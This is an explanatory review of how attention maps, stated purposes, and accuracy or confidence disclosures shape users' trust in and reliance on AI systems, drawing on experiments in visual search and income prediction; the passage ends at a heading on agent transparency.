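# Comparing attention maps, stated goals and reliability information as explanations for users of AI

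## What attention maps, stated goals and reliability information tell a user

An explanation of an AI system is anything a user sees about the system beyond its answer. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds such explanations and tests them on people. It grew quickly in the 2010s around neural networks, which had become good at recognising images but were still very hard to interpret. A trained network is a large set of numbers, and reading them does not show why the network labelled a particular photograph "cat". Researchers hoped that explanations would let users judge when to believe a system and when to overrule it.

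In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023), participants had five seconds to look at a picture of a human body shape, which an AI system classed as normal or obese. The designer of such a system could show only its answer, or could also state its goal in a sentence at the bottom of the screen, explaining that it screens for obesity from body shape as part of health counselling. The designer could also show an attention map (also called a heatmap or saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the answer. Or the designer could add reliability information, for example that the system gets 80 of every 100 such pictures right, or that its confidence in this one is low.

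Users learn quite different things from attention maps, stated goals and reliability information, and someone could know any one of these without being able to guess the others.

### Purpose, process and performance

The usual way to sort these explanations comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to trust machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation* groups the information that people can base trust on into three categories. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far and how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithm suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its current use matches that intent. These categories closely resemble ones from research on trust between people, where Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995)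 argued that we judge others by their ability, their integrity and their goodwill towards us.

Reliability information describes performance, a stated goal describes purpose, and a heatmap describes a small part of process. Lee and See advised designers to show a machine's intermediate results in a form its operators could follow. A heatmap is one such result, but users must work out for themselves how the network interpreted the region it marks. The one-sentence goal covers only part of purpose, since Lee and See's advice on purpose also included the design basis and the range of applications.

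People use one type of information to draw conclusions about another. A user who sees the heatmap settle on the waist may conclude that the system is using sensible evidence, and therefore that it is probably accurate. Lee and See thought a display that supports such inferences would make trust more appropriate, and that trust would suffer when the inferences conflict. For example, the screen might say that the system judges body shape while the heatmap highlights the wall behind the body. Similarly, Maehigashi and colleagues found that their models relied on marginal information in the pictures, and the researchers removed the backgrounds to get more interpretable heatmaps.

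A new system has no track record, but users can learn its purpose immediately, so their early trust may rest on purpose alone. Lee and See warned that trust that has only one basis can be fragile.

The explanations also differ in whether they change from picture to picture, which affects whether they can help users catch mistakes. A stated goal and an overall accuracy figure are the same for every picture, so they cannot show which answers are wrong. They can still be useful. Someone who gets 60% of the pictures right unaided, and learns that the system gets 80%, has good reason to defer to it in most disagreements, and a stated goal can warn a user against relying on the system for a case its designers never had in mind. A heatmap and a confidence figure for the individual case change with each picture, so they could in principle help users tell right answers from wrong ones. This works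 only if wrong answers tend to come with a visibly different map or a lower figure, and if users notice.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Maehigashi and colleagues made their heatmaps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which they describe as the most popular method for explaining image recognition by convolutional neural networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

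A convolutional network passes a picture through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The pattern might be an edge in an early layer or part of an object in a late one. Each grid keeps the picture's layout, so its top left corner corresponds to the picture's top left corner. The final layers discard that layout and produce one score per class.

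Grad-CAM starts from the score for the class of interest, $y^c$, and works backwards to the feature maps, usually those of the last convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The gradient of the score with respect to that number measures how fast the score would rise if the number rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map, which gives the map a single weight:

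$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The weight is large and positive if more of that pattern would push the score for class $c$ up, and negative if it would push the score down. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

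ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colours it in.

In a toy example, two feature maps each have two rows of two cells. The first has 4 and 0 in its top row, 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of 0.5. The second has 0 and 3 in its top row, 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 2.0 at top left, −1.2 at top right, 0.1 at bottom left and 0 at bottom right. ReLU changes the −1.2 to 0, so the heatmap is bright at top left and blank or nearly blank everywhere else.

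The top right cell therefore looks the same as the bottom right one, even though it held fairly strong evidence against the class and the bottom right cell held no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues had a good reason to remove negative values. Negative cells probably belong to another class in the picture, and the researchers found that maps made without the ReLU step were worse at locating the object. Discarding the dog is right if the job is to find the cat in a photograph of both. But a user deciding whether to believe "obese" might well want to see what counted towards "normal".

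The maps are also coarse. A grid of 14 by 14 cells covered the whole photograph in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. The obesity model of Maehigashi and colleagues used 160 by 160 pixel pictures, and the layer they visualised had eight feature maps of 23 by 23 cells.

Heatmaps are coarse and, more broadly, they show which parts of an image mattered to the network but not why. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the map in their own example easily finds the cat, but it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They combined Grad-CAM with a finer-grained method, which brought out the stripes, ears and eyes, but the user still has to guess that the stripes mattered because they were stripes. Maehigashi and colleagues state that people have much difficulty working out from heatmaps alone how an AI system recognises an image. Grad-CAM can also produce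 a heatmap for any class the user asks about, so wrong answers get heatmaps just as right ones do.

It is easy to confuse a heatmap's interpretability with its faithfulness. Interpretability is how well people say they can tell from the heatmap how the system reached its answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the heatmap reflects what drove the answer. A heatmap can be interpretable but unfaithful, for instance if it highlights the waist when the network was responding to something else. Grad-CAM is an approximation because its weights come from treating the later part of the network as roughly linear. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, note more generally that explanations computed after the fact lose information about the model, and that this simplification also makes them easier to understand.

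The name "attention map" can also refer to two different things. Many current AI systems are transformers, networks with a built-in mechanism called attention, which assigns weights that determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Researchers can display these weights as heatmaps too. The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes such heatmaps, including some from the transformer BERT on a task of answering questions about pictures. A transformer uses its attention weights to compute its answer, whereas a Grad-CAM map is calculated separately afterwards, for one chosen class, and doesn't require the network to have an attention mechanism. When Maehigashi and colleagues write about "AI attention", they mean Grad-CAM.

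Selvaraju and colleagues found in tests that their maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave identical answers. This is encouraging for choosing between systems, but someone at a screening desk usually has only one system and needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which the user expects the system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed if it fails. Most later work on AI uses this definition. Reliance is the observable act of using the system. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may trust their own judgement more. Others rely on a system they doubt because they are too busy to do the work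 themselves.

Confusing trust with reliance has made the literature harder to interpret. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and reported that heatmaps and examples raised trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases where people went along with the machine. Cheng and colleagues showed people the workings of a university admissions algorithm and reported that trust, which they measured with a questionnaire, did not change. The two teams measured different things, so their findings only appear to conflict. Scharowski and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally.

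Experiments can separate two forms of reliance on an AI system. Delegation is handing a case to the system before seeing its answer, and acceptance is adopting an answer the system has already shown. The form of reliance affects what an explanation can do. In the delegation version of the experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, participants saw the heatmap and the system's answer only after deciding to hand over the picture, so the heatmap could influence only their next decision. In the acceptance version, participants could see the heatmap while deciding whether to accept the answer.

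The original papers use "reliance" and "compliance" in different ways. Maehigashi and colleagues call delegation "reliance" and acceptance "compliance". Lee and See report an older usage from Meyer, based on alarms, in which an operator complies by acting when the alarm sounds and relies by not intervening while the system indicates that all is well. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, stay close to Meyer. They define compliance as actively following a recommendation or an alarm and reliance as passively leaving the system alone, and they treat delegation as a separate behaviour. So a finding that an explanation "raised reliance" might mean that people handed over more cases, took more advice, or interfered less.

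Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them. They also define resolution, which is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Resolution is poor if users trust a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function or moment, rather than on an overall impression of the system. A user could be well calibrated on average about a system that is right 80% of the time and still have no idea when it is wrong.

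Users overrely on a system when they follow it though it is wrong, and underrely when they reject it though it is right. An explanation can affect either. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, points out that explanations can expose wrong answers as well as support right ones, and that researchers have mostly focused on supporting right ones. Lee and See first advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. By that standard, a rise in trust is not enough to show that an explanation succeeded.

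### How researchers measure trust

Researchers mostly measure users' trust by asking them about it. Kohn and colleagues catalogued sixteen kinds of self-report measure in research on automation. The most common were scales that researchers had made up for their own experiments, often a single question such as "How much do you trust this system?" These take seconds to answer and hardly interrupt the task, but nobody has validated most of them, and they make experiments hard to compare.

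The most widely used published questionnaire, by a wide margin, is Jian, Bisantz and Drury's from 2000. Respondents rate how far they agree with twelve statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. Other questionnaires measure separate components of trust. Madsen and Gregor's has 25 items under five headings, among them perceived reliability, perceived understandability and faith. Chancey and colleagues reworked it in 2017 so that the headings matched Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, which suits it to comparing explanations of those three kinds. In the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, respondents rate how well words such as "reliable" or "competent" fit the system, or reply that a word does not apply. Maehigashi and colleagues used eight of its words to measure what they call cognitive trust, the expectation that the system will perform well, and added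 three more ("secure", "comfortable" and "content") for emotional trust.

Whether a study finds that an explanation changed users' trust can depend on which trust questionnaire the participants filled in. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments. All the students worked with an imperfect warning system and filled in both the Jian and the Chancey questionnaires. The two scales were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust statements modestly predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, but its distrust statements predicted none of them. In one experiment, people who did three tasks at once reported more trust than people who did two on the Jian scale, but about the same trust on the Chancey scale. The simulators used a simple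 alarm, so the gap between the scales might be narrower or wider with a modern image classifier.

Distrust seems to be more than low trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale with 1,485 people, who watched an automated vehicle or a chatbot behave in a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. The original single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. This matters for explanations because the ideal user of an imperfect system would probably score fairly high on both, using the system readily while watching for errors. A single trust score cannot distinguish that person from someone who is lukewarm about it.

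### More agreement is not better use

The easiest behaviour to count is how often people agree with the system, and the overview *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers have typically measured reliance as acceptance of advice. That count can mislead, as simple arithmetic shows.

If a system is right on 80 of 100 pictures, each with two possible answers, a user who accepts every answer scores 80. A second user accepts 95% of the system's right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. This user gets 76 pictures right by accepting and 10 by rejecting, and so scores 86 despite agreeing with the system less often than the first user.

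The second user accepted 86 answers, 76 right and 10 wrong. This number equals the user's score only because the user rejected exactly half the wrong answers. A third user who also accepts 86 answers, but picks them blindly, would on average accept about 69 of the right answers and reject about 3 of the wrong ones, for a score near 72. The two users agree with the AI equally often, but their scores differ by about 14 points.

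Suppose the second user now gets an explanation that is merely persuasive. The user accepts all 80 right answers, up from 76, and 16 wrong answers, up from 10. Agreement rises from 86 to 96, and trust as measured by the questionnaire quite possibly rises too, but the score falls from 86 to 84.

In general, if the system is right with probability $p$, and the user accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong ones, the user's accuracy in a two-choice task is

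$$pa + (1-p)r$$

Users do better than the system only when they reject more wrong answers than right ones. If the system is 80% reliable, a user who rejects 5% of the right answers must catch more than 20% of the wrong ones. If it is 95% reliable, the same user must catch more than 95% of the wrong ones, which few people will manage. The more reliable the system, the less an explanation can improve on accepting every answer, and the more harm it does if it makes people second-guess right answers.

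Even a proper count of overreliance omits what the user would have answered alone. Casolin and colleagues explain the remedy, in which the participant answers first, then sees the system's answer, then gives a final one. Suppose the second user was initially right on 72 pictures: 60 of the 80 that the system got right, and 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. On the other 8 that the system got wrong, the user had independently made the same mistake. Of the 10 wrong answers the user ended up accepting, only 2 replaced a correct one. A traditional count treats all 10 as overreliance, though on the other 8 the user had no correct answer to give up.

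In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use the first answer in this way. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to the system's answer when the user was wrong at first and the system was right, here 16 out of 20 cases, or 0.80. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their first answer when it was right and the system was wrong, here 10 out of 12 cases, or about 0.83. An explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones should raise at least one of these measures without lowering the other. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the system will raise the first and lower the second.

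Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, screened 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten of the 22 used Schemmer's approach and ten used the traditional count. Twenty collected a first answer from participants before showing them the advice. These are the more careful experiments, because the selection excluded those that had only recorded things like agreement or accuracy. Collecting a first answer also has a drawback, since people who have committed to an answer may weigh advice differently from people who see the advice straight away, as they do in many real systems.

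### Visual search as a test

This counting requires someone to know the right answer, and in visual search the right answer is easy to establish. In a visual search task, a person looks through a cluttered picture for a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed suitcase, a flaw on a product or one odd letter among many similar ones, and reports whether it is there or where it is. Psychologists have used the task for decades, and people do it for a living in airports, factories and hospitals. Judging obesity from body shape is similar, but it is not visual search, because the person judges the whole figure instead of looking for a target in it.

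The experimenter who put the target in the picture knows exactly which answers are right. Difficulty is adjustable: more clutter, a target that looks more like its surroundings or less time to look will all make the search harder. That allows a test of whether an explanation helps only when people are struggling. The experimenter can also fix how often the AI system errs and on which pictures, and can tell its misses from its false alarms, which a single accuracy figure lumps together. (How much an alarm is worth depends as well on how rare the targets are.)

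Heatmaps also have a clear use in search tasks, which is to show where the target is. An indirect cue indicates that a target is present, and a direct cue also marks its location. This is about the most favourable setting for a visual explanation, because users can check the marked spot at a glance and the target is either there or not. If heatmaps fail to help people catch errors under these conditions, they are unlikely to do better in tasks where location is only a small part of the answer.

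Pictures can persuade people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lee and See describe target detection research by Yeh and Wickens in which more realistic imagery increased people's trust and their reliance on the system's cues. They also cite work by Ockerman in which detailed pictures made pilots more inclined to follow an aid blindly.

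## Telling users how accurate a system is: soldier detection and income prediction

An accuracy figure is the easiest explanation to produce, because the designer only has to test the system and count its mistakes. Users still have to decide what to do with the figure. In some early experiments on that decision, around 2000, students in Oklahoma did visual searches with the help of an automated aid.

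### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a task in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, for roughly three quarters of a second each. Around half contained one soldier in camouflage, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes not. The researchers told the students that a computer routine would scan each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The result appeared as "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. This was an indirect cue, since it gave no location. Students then gave their own answer without time pressure and rated their confidence in it.

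*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment with 91 students, some of whom worked without an aid. The others saw the aid's verdict before they answered. The aid was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. (These rates come from signal detection theory, and pure guessing would give 0.5.) The researchers concluded that students overrelied on the aid more than they underrelied on it, whatever its reliability.

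That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who takes an aid's advice into account will make more errors when the advice is wrong than when it is right, even if they weigh it perfectly. By this measure, a student who sensibly followed a 90% aid on every hard slide would seem to rely on it far too much. I is more worrying that the level of reliability made no difference, since students should have relied much more on the 90% aid than on the 60% one, which was only slightly better than chance. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that the students got the figure early on, and that continual feedback might have had more effect.

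In other experiments, the students answered first and then saw the aid's answer. After the 200 slides, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides, and each student chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Among students who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

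The students also wrote down their reasons, and in one experiment 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Some felt they should earn the coupons by their own work, and one wrote that this seemed more "fair". The stakes were also low. If a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 20, choosing the aid would add one correct answer in ten, worth 50 cents.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between these experiments to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking carefully. Students who have already answered cannot take the shortcut. This is plausible, but timing may not account for the whole difference, because one experiment measured many quick judgements and the other measured a single choice about coupons.

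*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. According to the summary in *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), students who learned the aid's total number of errors rated it more favourably than students who did not. Even so, students were generally biased towards relying on themselves. They spoke better of automated aids than of human ones but were more likely to underuse the automated aids.

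Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people expect automation to be nearly perfect. In one experiment, students heard in advance that their aid was not perfect and estimated how many errors it would make in 200 slides. They expected about 14 errors from a machine and about 46 from a previous participant. Because users expect so few errors from a machine, they can lose a lot of trust in it when they see it make mistakes.

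In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) then tried explaining the mistakes. In three studies with the same kind of slides, students initially trusted the aid, but after seeing it err they distrusted even reliable aids. Knowing why the aid might err prevented this distrust and increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

A contrast detector might, for example, mistake a shadow for a person. Users who knew this could catch errors by being suspicious of slides with person-shaped shadows. But if the slides were shown as briefly as in the earlier experiments, students would have had little chance to check. The explanation would then mainly have given them a reason to excuse the aid's errors, whether the aid was good or bad.

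### Stated and observed accuracy

The students could draw on both the researchers' figures and their own experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated these two sources of information. They told laypeople how accurate a model had been on test data and then let them see how accurate it was in practice. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy. Users may therefore give less weight to a good test result once they have seen how the system performs in practice.

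Bayes' rule gives a standard for how fast experience should change a belief about accuracy. Suppose a user thinks that a system is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, seven of them right. The system then gets four of its next ten answers right. Adding the imagined answers to the real ones gives 11 right out of 20, so the user's estimate should fall to 55%. A user who adjusts only half as much will still think the system is right 62.5% of the time.

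*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that participants changed their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy in the right direction, but at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. The 240 participants used one simulated system for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, with outputs scripted to fix its accuracy in each task. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting rating for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, although the system's accuracy there was different.

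Those beliefs were the main predictor of whether participants accepted the AI's output (which the paper calls delegation). So someone who has watched an assistant correct commas all morning may be too ready to believe what it says about a photograph. A separate accuracy figure for each task might help prevent this, but a single figure for the whole assistant would do little.

Telling people how accurate an AI is on the task at hand may not be enough to get them to use its good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their accuracy rose substantially when they saw its answer, but only to 49.8%, and it was 48.8% after they had also seen an explanation. If the AI did as well on these problems as it had in the past, accepting every answer would have raised their accuracy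 by about another 26 points. Their confidence still rose. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation, with each extra point of initial confidence cutting the odds by about 42%. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

### What "90% accurate" leaves out

A detector is right when it raises an alarm and a target is there (a hit), or stays silent and there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays silent and a target is there (a miss), or raises an alarm and there is none (a false alarm). Overall accuracy combines hits and correct rejections into one figure. Du and colleagues sort reliability information by how it combines the counts of these four outcomes.

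Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a target, and the detector's hit rate and correct-rejection rate are both 90%. It catches 90 of the 100 targets and misses 10. It correctly rejects 810 of the 900 empty images and raises a false alarm on the other 90.

| Form of reliability information | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of all images that the detector gets right | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
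| Hit rate | Share of target images that set off an alarm | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| Correct-rejection rate | Share of empty images that the detector passes | 810 of 900 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are right | 90 of 180 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of all-clears that are right | 810 of 820 ≈ 99% |

An alarm from this 90% accurate detector is right only half the time. A detector that never raised an alarm would also be 90% accurate, because 90% of the images contain no soldiers.

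The predictive values depend on the base rate, which is how common targets are. If $h$ is the hit rate, $c$ the correct-rejection rate and $b$ the base rate, then the probability that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

With the same detector, this probability is 90% if half the images contain a target and about 8% if one in a hundred does. Someone looking at an alarm needs the predictive value, but designers often have the hit and correct-rejection rates instead. Converting these rates into a predictive value is hard for users, who may not know the base rate or may ignore it. They may also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. In Du and colleagues' own example, an airport scanner has hit and correct-rejection rates of 95% and 1% of bags contain a threat, so an alarm is right about 16% of the time.

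### Which figures help people who have other work to do

Du and colleagues tested these disclosures on 60 university students, who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a crosshair, as if keeping a swarm of drones level, and they reported whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. The photographs were on a separate screen, so students lost tracking points when they looked at them. A detector gave a spoken alert, "Danger", when it recognised a person and was otherwise silent. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and 30% of the trials contained a person.

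Every student did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. One group saw each detector's overall accuracy, another saw its predictive values, and another saw its hit and correct-rejection rates. The researchers taught the students what the figures meant, had them work through a calculation, and kept the figures on the screen throughout. The table lists the weaker detector's results first.

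| Figures on the screen | Values | Silent trials in which students did not check the photographs | Total score per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | alarm 54%, silence 92%; alarm 78%, silence 97% | 84%; 91% | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 10.58; 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69%; 93% and 89% | 38%; 60% | 9.93; 11.38 |

The choice of figures made no significant difference to trust ratings or to how often students reported a threat based on the alarm alone, but it had a large effect on what they did when the detector was silent. Students given predictive values mostly kept tracking, while students given hit and correct-rejection rates kept checking the photographs. The students who kept checking had significantly lower total scores than either of the other groups.

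That gap came entirely from tracking. Detection accuracy was about the same in every group, at 84% to 86% with the weaker detector and 90% to 91% with the stronger one. Good figures helped students decide when looking wasn't worth it, but didn't make them better at telling correct alarms from false ones.

The students also seem to have taken the numbers at face value. Across the six conditions, the share of silent trials they left unchecked rose with whichever on-screen number appeared to describe silence (69%, 74%, 89%, 90%, 92% and 97%). Six averages are limited evidence, but a student who saw a correct-rejection rate of 69% may well have thought that silence was right 69% of the time, when it was right 92% of the time.

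Du and colleagues mistakenly treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so that if the detector's silence is right 97% of the time, users should leave it unchecked 97% of the time. Users cannot tell which silences are wrong, so they have the same reason to check on every silent trial and should check either always or never. With the stronger detector, checking on a silent trial had a 3% chance of gaining up to 5 points, which is at most 0.15 points on average, and it took time away from tracking, so never checking was probably best. The students given predictive values came closest to that, so correcting the mistake does not change how the disclosures rank. Every group was given figures, however, so the experiment cannot show how much any disclosure improves on telling users nothing.

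### Confidence in a single case

Predictive values give separate accuracy figures for alarms and all-clears, but the figure is the same for every alarm. A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that it is right in a particular case, so it could help users decide which alarms to doubt.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with a task without images. Participants read eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

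Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the model to be about equally good at the task. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so anything that made people agree with the machine more also made them more accurate. To narrow that gap, Zhang and colleagues gave their participants some training and showed next to each fact how many people in ten with that attribute earned over the threshold.

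In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Separately, half saw the model's prediction before deciding, while the others had to choose whether to delegate the case without seeing it. Participants relied on the model more when its confidence score was high, even when they couldn't see its prediction. But this did not make their final decisions more accurate.

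Suppose the model is right in 95% of its confident cases and 60% of its doubtful ones. A user who decides the doubtful cases themselves improves overall accuracy only if they get more than 60% of those cases right. Someone who gets 80% of all cases right may still fall short on the doubtful ones, because the income of a person with an unusual mix of age, job and education is hard for anyone to predict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a confidence score helps when users know something that the model does not. They had told some participants that the model did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts, but leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

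The second experiment tested explanations of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The researchers thought that the explanation for a doubtful prediction might show that no fact counted for much, and that users might take this as a warning. The explanations had no perceivable effect on calibration. Giving the doubt as a number worked better than leaving users to infer it from an explanation.

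Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, gave a modified version of the task to 112 people and got a more favourable result for accuracy. Confidence information was enough to improve performance. Explanations improved people's understanding of the model, both by their own ratings and on the researchers' tests.

Papantonis and Belle may have got different results from Zhang and colleagues because of the cases they chose. They picked 56 cases in four equal groups, one made up of cases where people were unsure and the model was confident. This guaranteed that following a confident model would help in some cases. The model was also somewhat more accurate than people, at 75% against about 66% in a pilot test.

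### More information helped only with the least reliable system

In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the income task to test whether an explanation's value depends on the system's accuracy. Each of the 54 participants made 20 decisions with the AI at 60% accuracy, 20 at 75% and 20 at 90%. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw charts for the two facts that mattered most to the prediction, and a third saw the charts and a confidence score. After each decision, participants found out whether they and the AI had been right.

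At 75% and 90% reliability, the additional information had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI. At 60%, it raised agreement: people accepted more of the AI's right answers, with no significant increase in the wrong answers they accepted. This is a partial success at helping users tell right answers from wrong ones, because people did not get better at rejecting wrong answers. The group with confidence scores did no better than the group with charts alone, and took longer to decide than the group that saw only answers.

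The charts may have helped mainly by giving participants evidence about the person's income, which would have been useful even without an AI, rather than by explaining the AI. They showed what proportion of people with each level of education and each type of job earned over $50,000, and highlighted the bar for the person in question. Zhang and colleagues had given similar figures to all their participants, so an explanation in their experiment could help only by adding something to those figures.

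The finding that people accepted no more wrong answers is also based on few cases. Each participant saw eight wrong answers at 60% reliability, five at 75% and only two at 90%. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in how they handled wrong answers.

### Giving the confident cases to the machine

If people make poor use of confidence scores, a designer can use the scores to decide which cases people see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this approach in fact-checking and found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement and less because they doubted the AI. This fits the soldier experiments, in which students who knew they had done worse than the aid still bet on themselves.

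The best policy the researchers found let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who would see the AI's full prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues add that their method accurately predicted the performance of policies they had not used to build it. This division is possible in fact-checking because a designer can automate part of the work, which may not be acceptable where a person has to answer for every decision.

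Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose keeping people in charge of every case but replacing a finely graded AI signal with a few broad levels. The designer sets the boundaries between levels to offset users' known biases. For instance, if people respond too weakly to a score of 85%, the designer could put it in the same top category as 99%. The label would still be true, since it would cover the whole range, but users would act on it more decisively.

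### When a confidence score misleads

All of these schemes depend on the scores being roughly accurate, and some models' scores are far off. If a system reports 95% confidence on each of 200 pictures but gets only 150 right, its accuracy is 75%, and users who trust the score will rely on the system too much. Zhang and colleagues checked their model before the experiment and found that its probabilities matched outcomes very well. Their results therefore apply to accurate scores, and users of an unchecked system can't count on the same benefit.

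Even an honest score is no help in spotting errors if, like an overall accuracy figure, it is the same for every picture.

Confidence scores that were accurate in testing can become wrong when the mix of cases changes. This may have happened in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, who set the AI's reliability by choosing how many of its right and wrong answers to include. Suppose their model was normally right 84% of the time, as Zhang and colleagues' was, and its scores were accurate at that rate. Including enough wrong answers in a block to lower reliability to 60% would reduce the odds of being right at every level of confidence. Answers shown with 90% confidence would then have been right only about 72% of the time. Participants would have had good reason to ignore the scores in that block, which might be why adding them to the charts did not help.

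Outside the laboratory, the share of alarms that are correct changes with the base rate, which is the proportion of images that contain a target. Suppose the designers of the detector with 90% hit and correct-rejection rates tested it on images of which half contained a target. They found that 90% of its alarms were correct, so they labeled each alarm with 90% confidence. At a checkpoint where one image in ten contains a target, the screen will still show 90%, but half the alarms will be false.

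## Telling users what a system is trying to do: vehicle teams and a security robot

An accuracy figure can become wrong when a system is used on a new mix of cases, but a statement of the system's purpose stays true. Researchers who work on military robots also wanted such statements for another reason. An operator in charge of several vehicles needs to know what each one will do next, and cannot learn that from a record of past successes.

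### The agent transparency model

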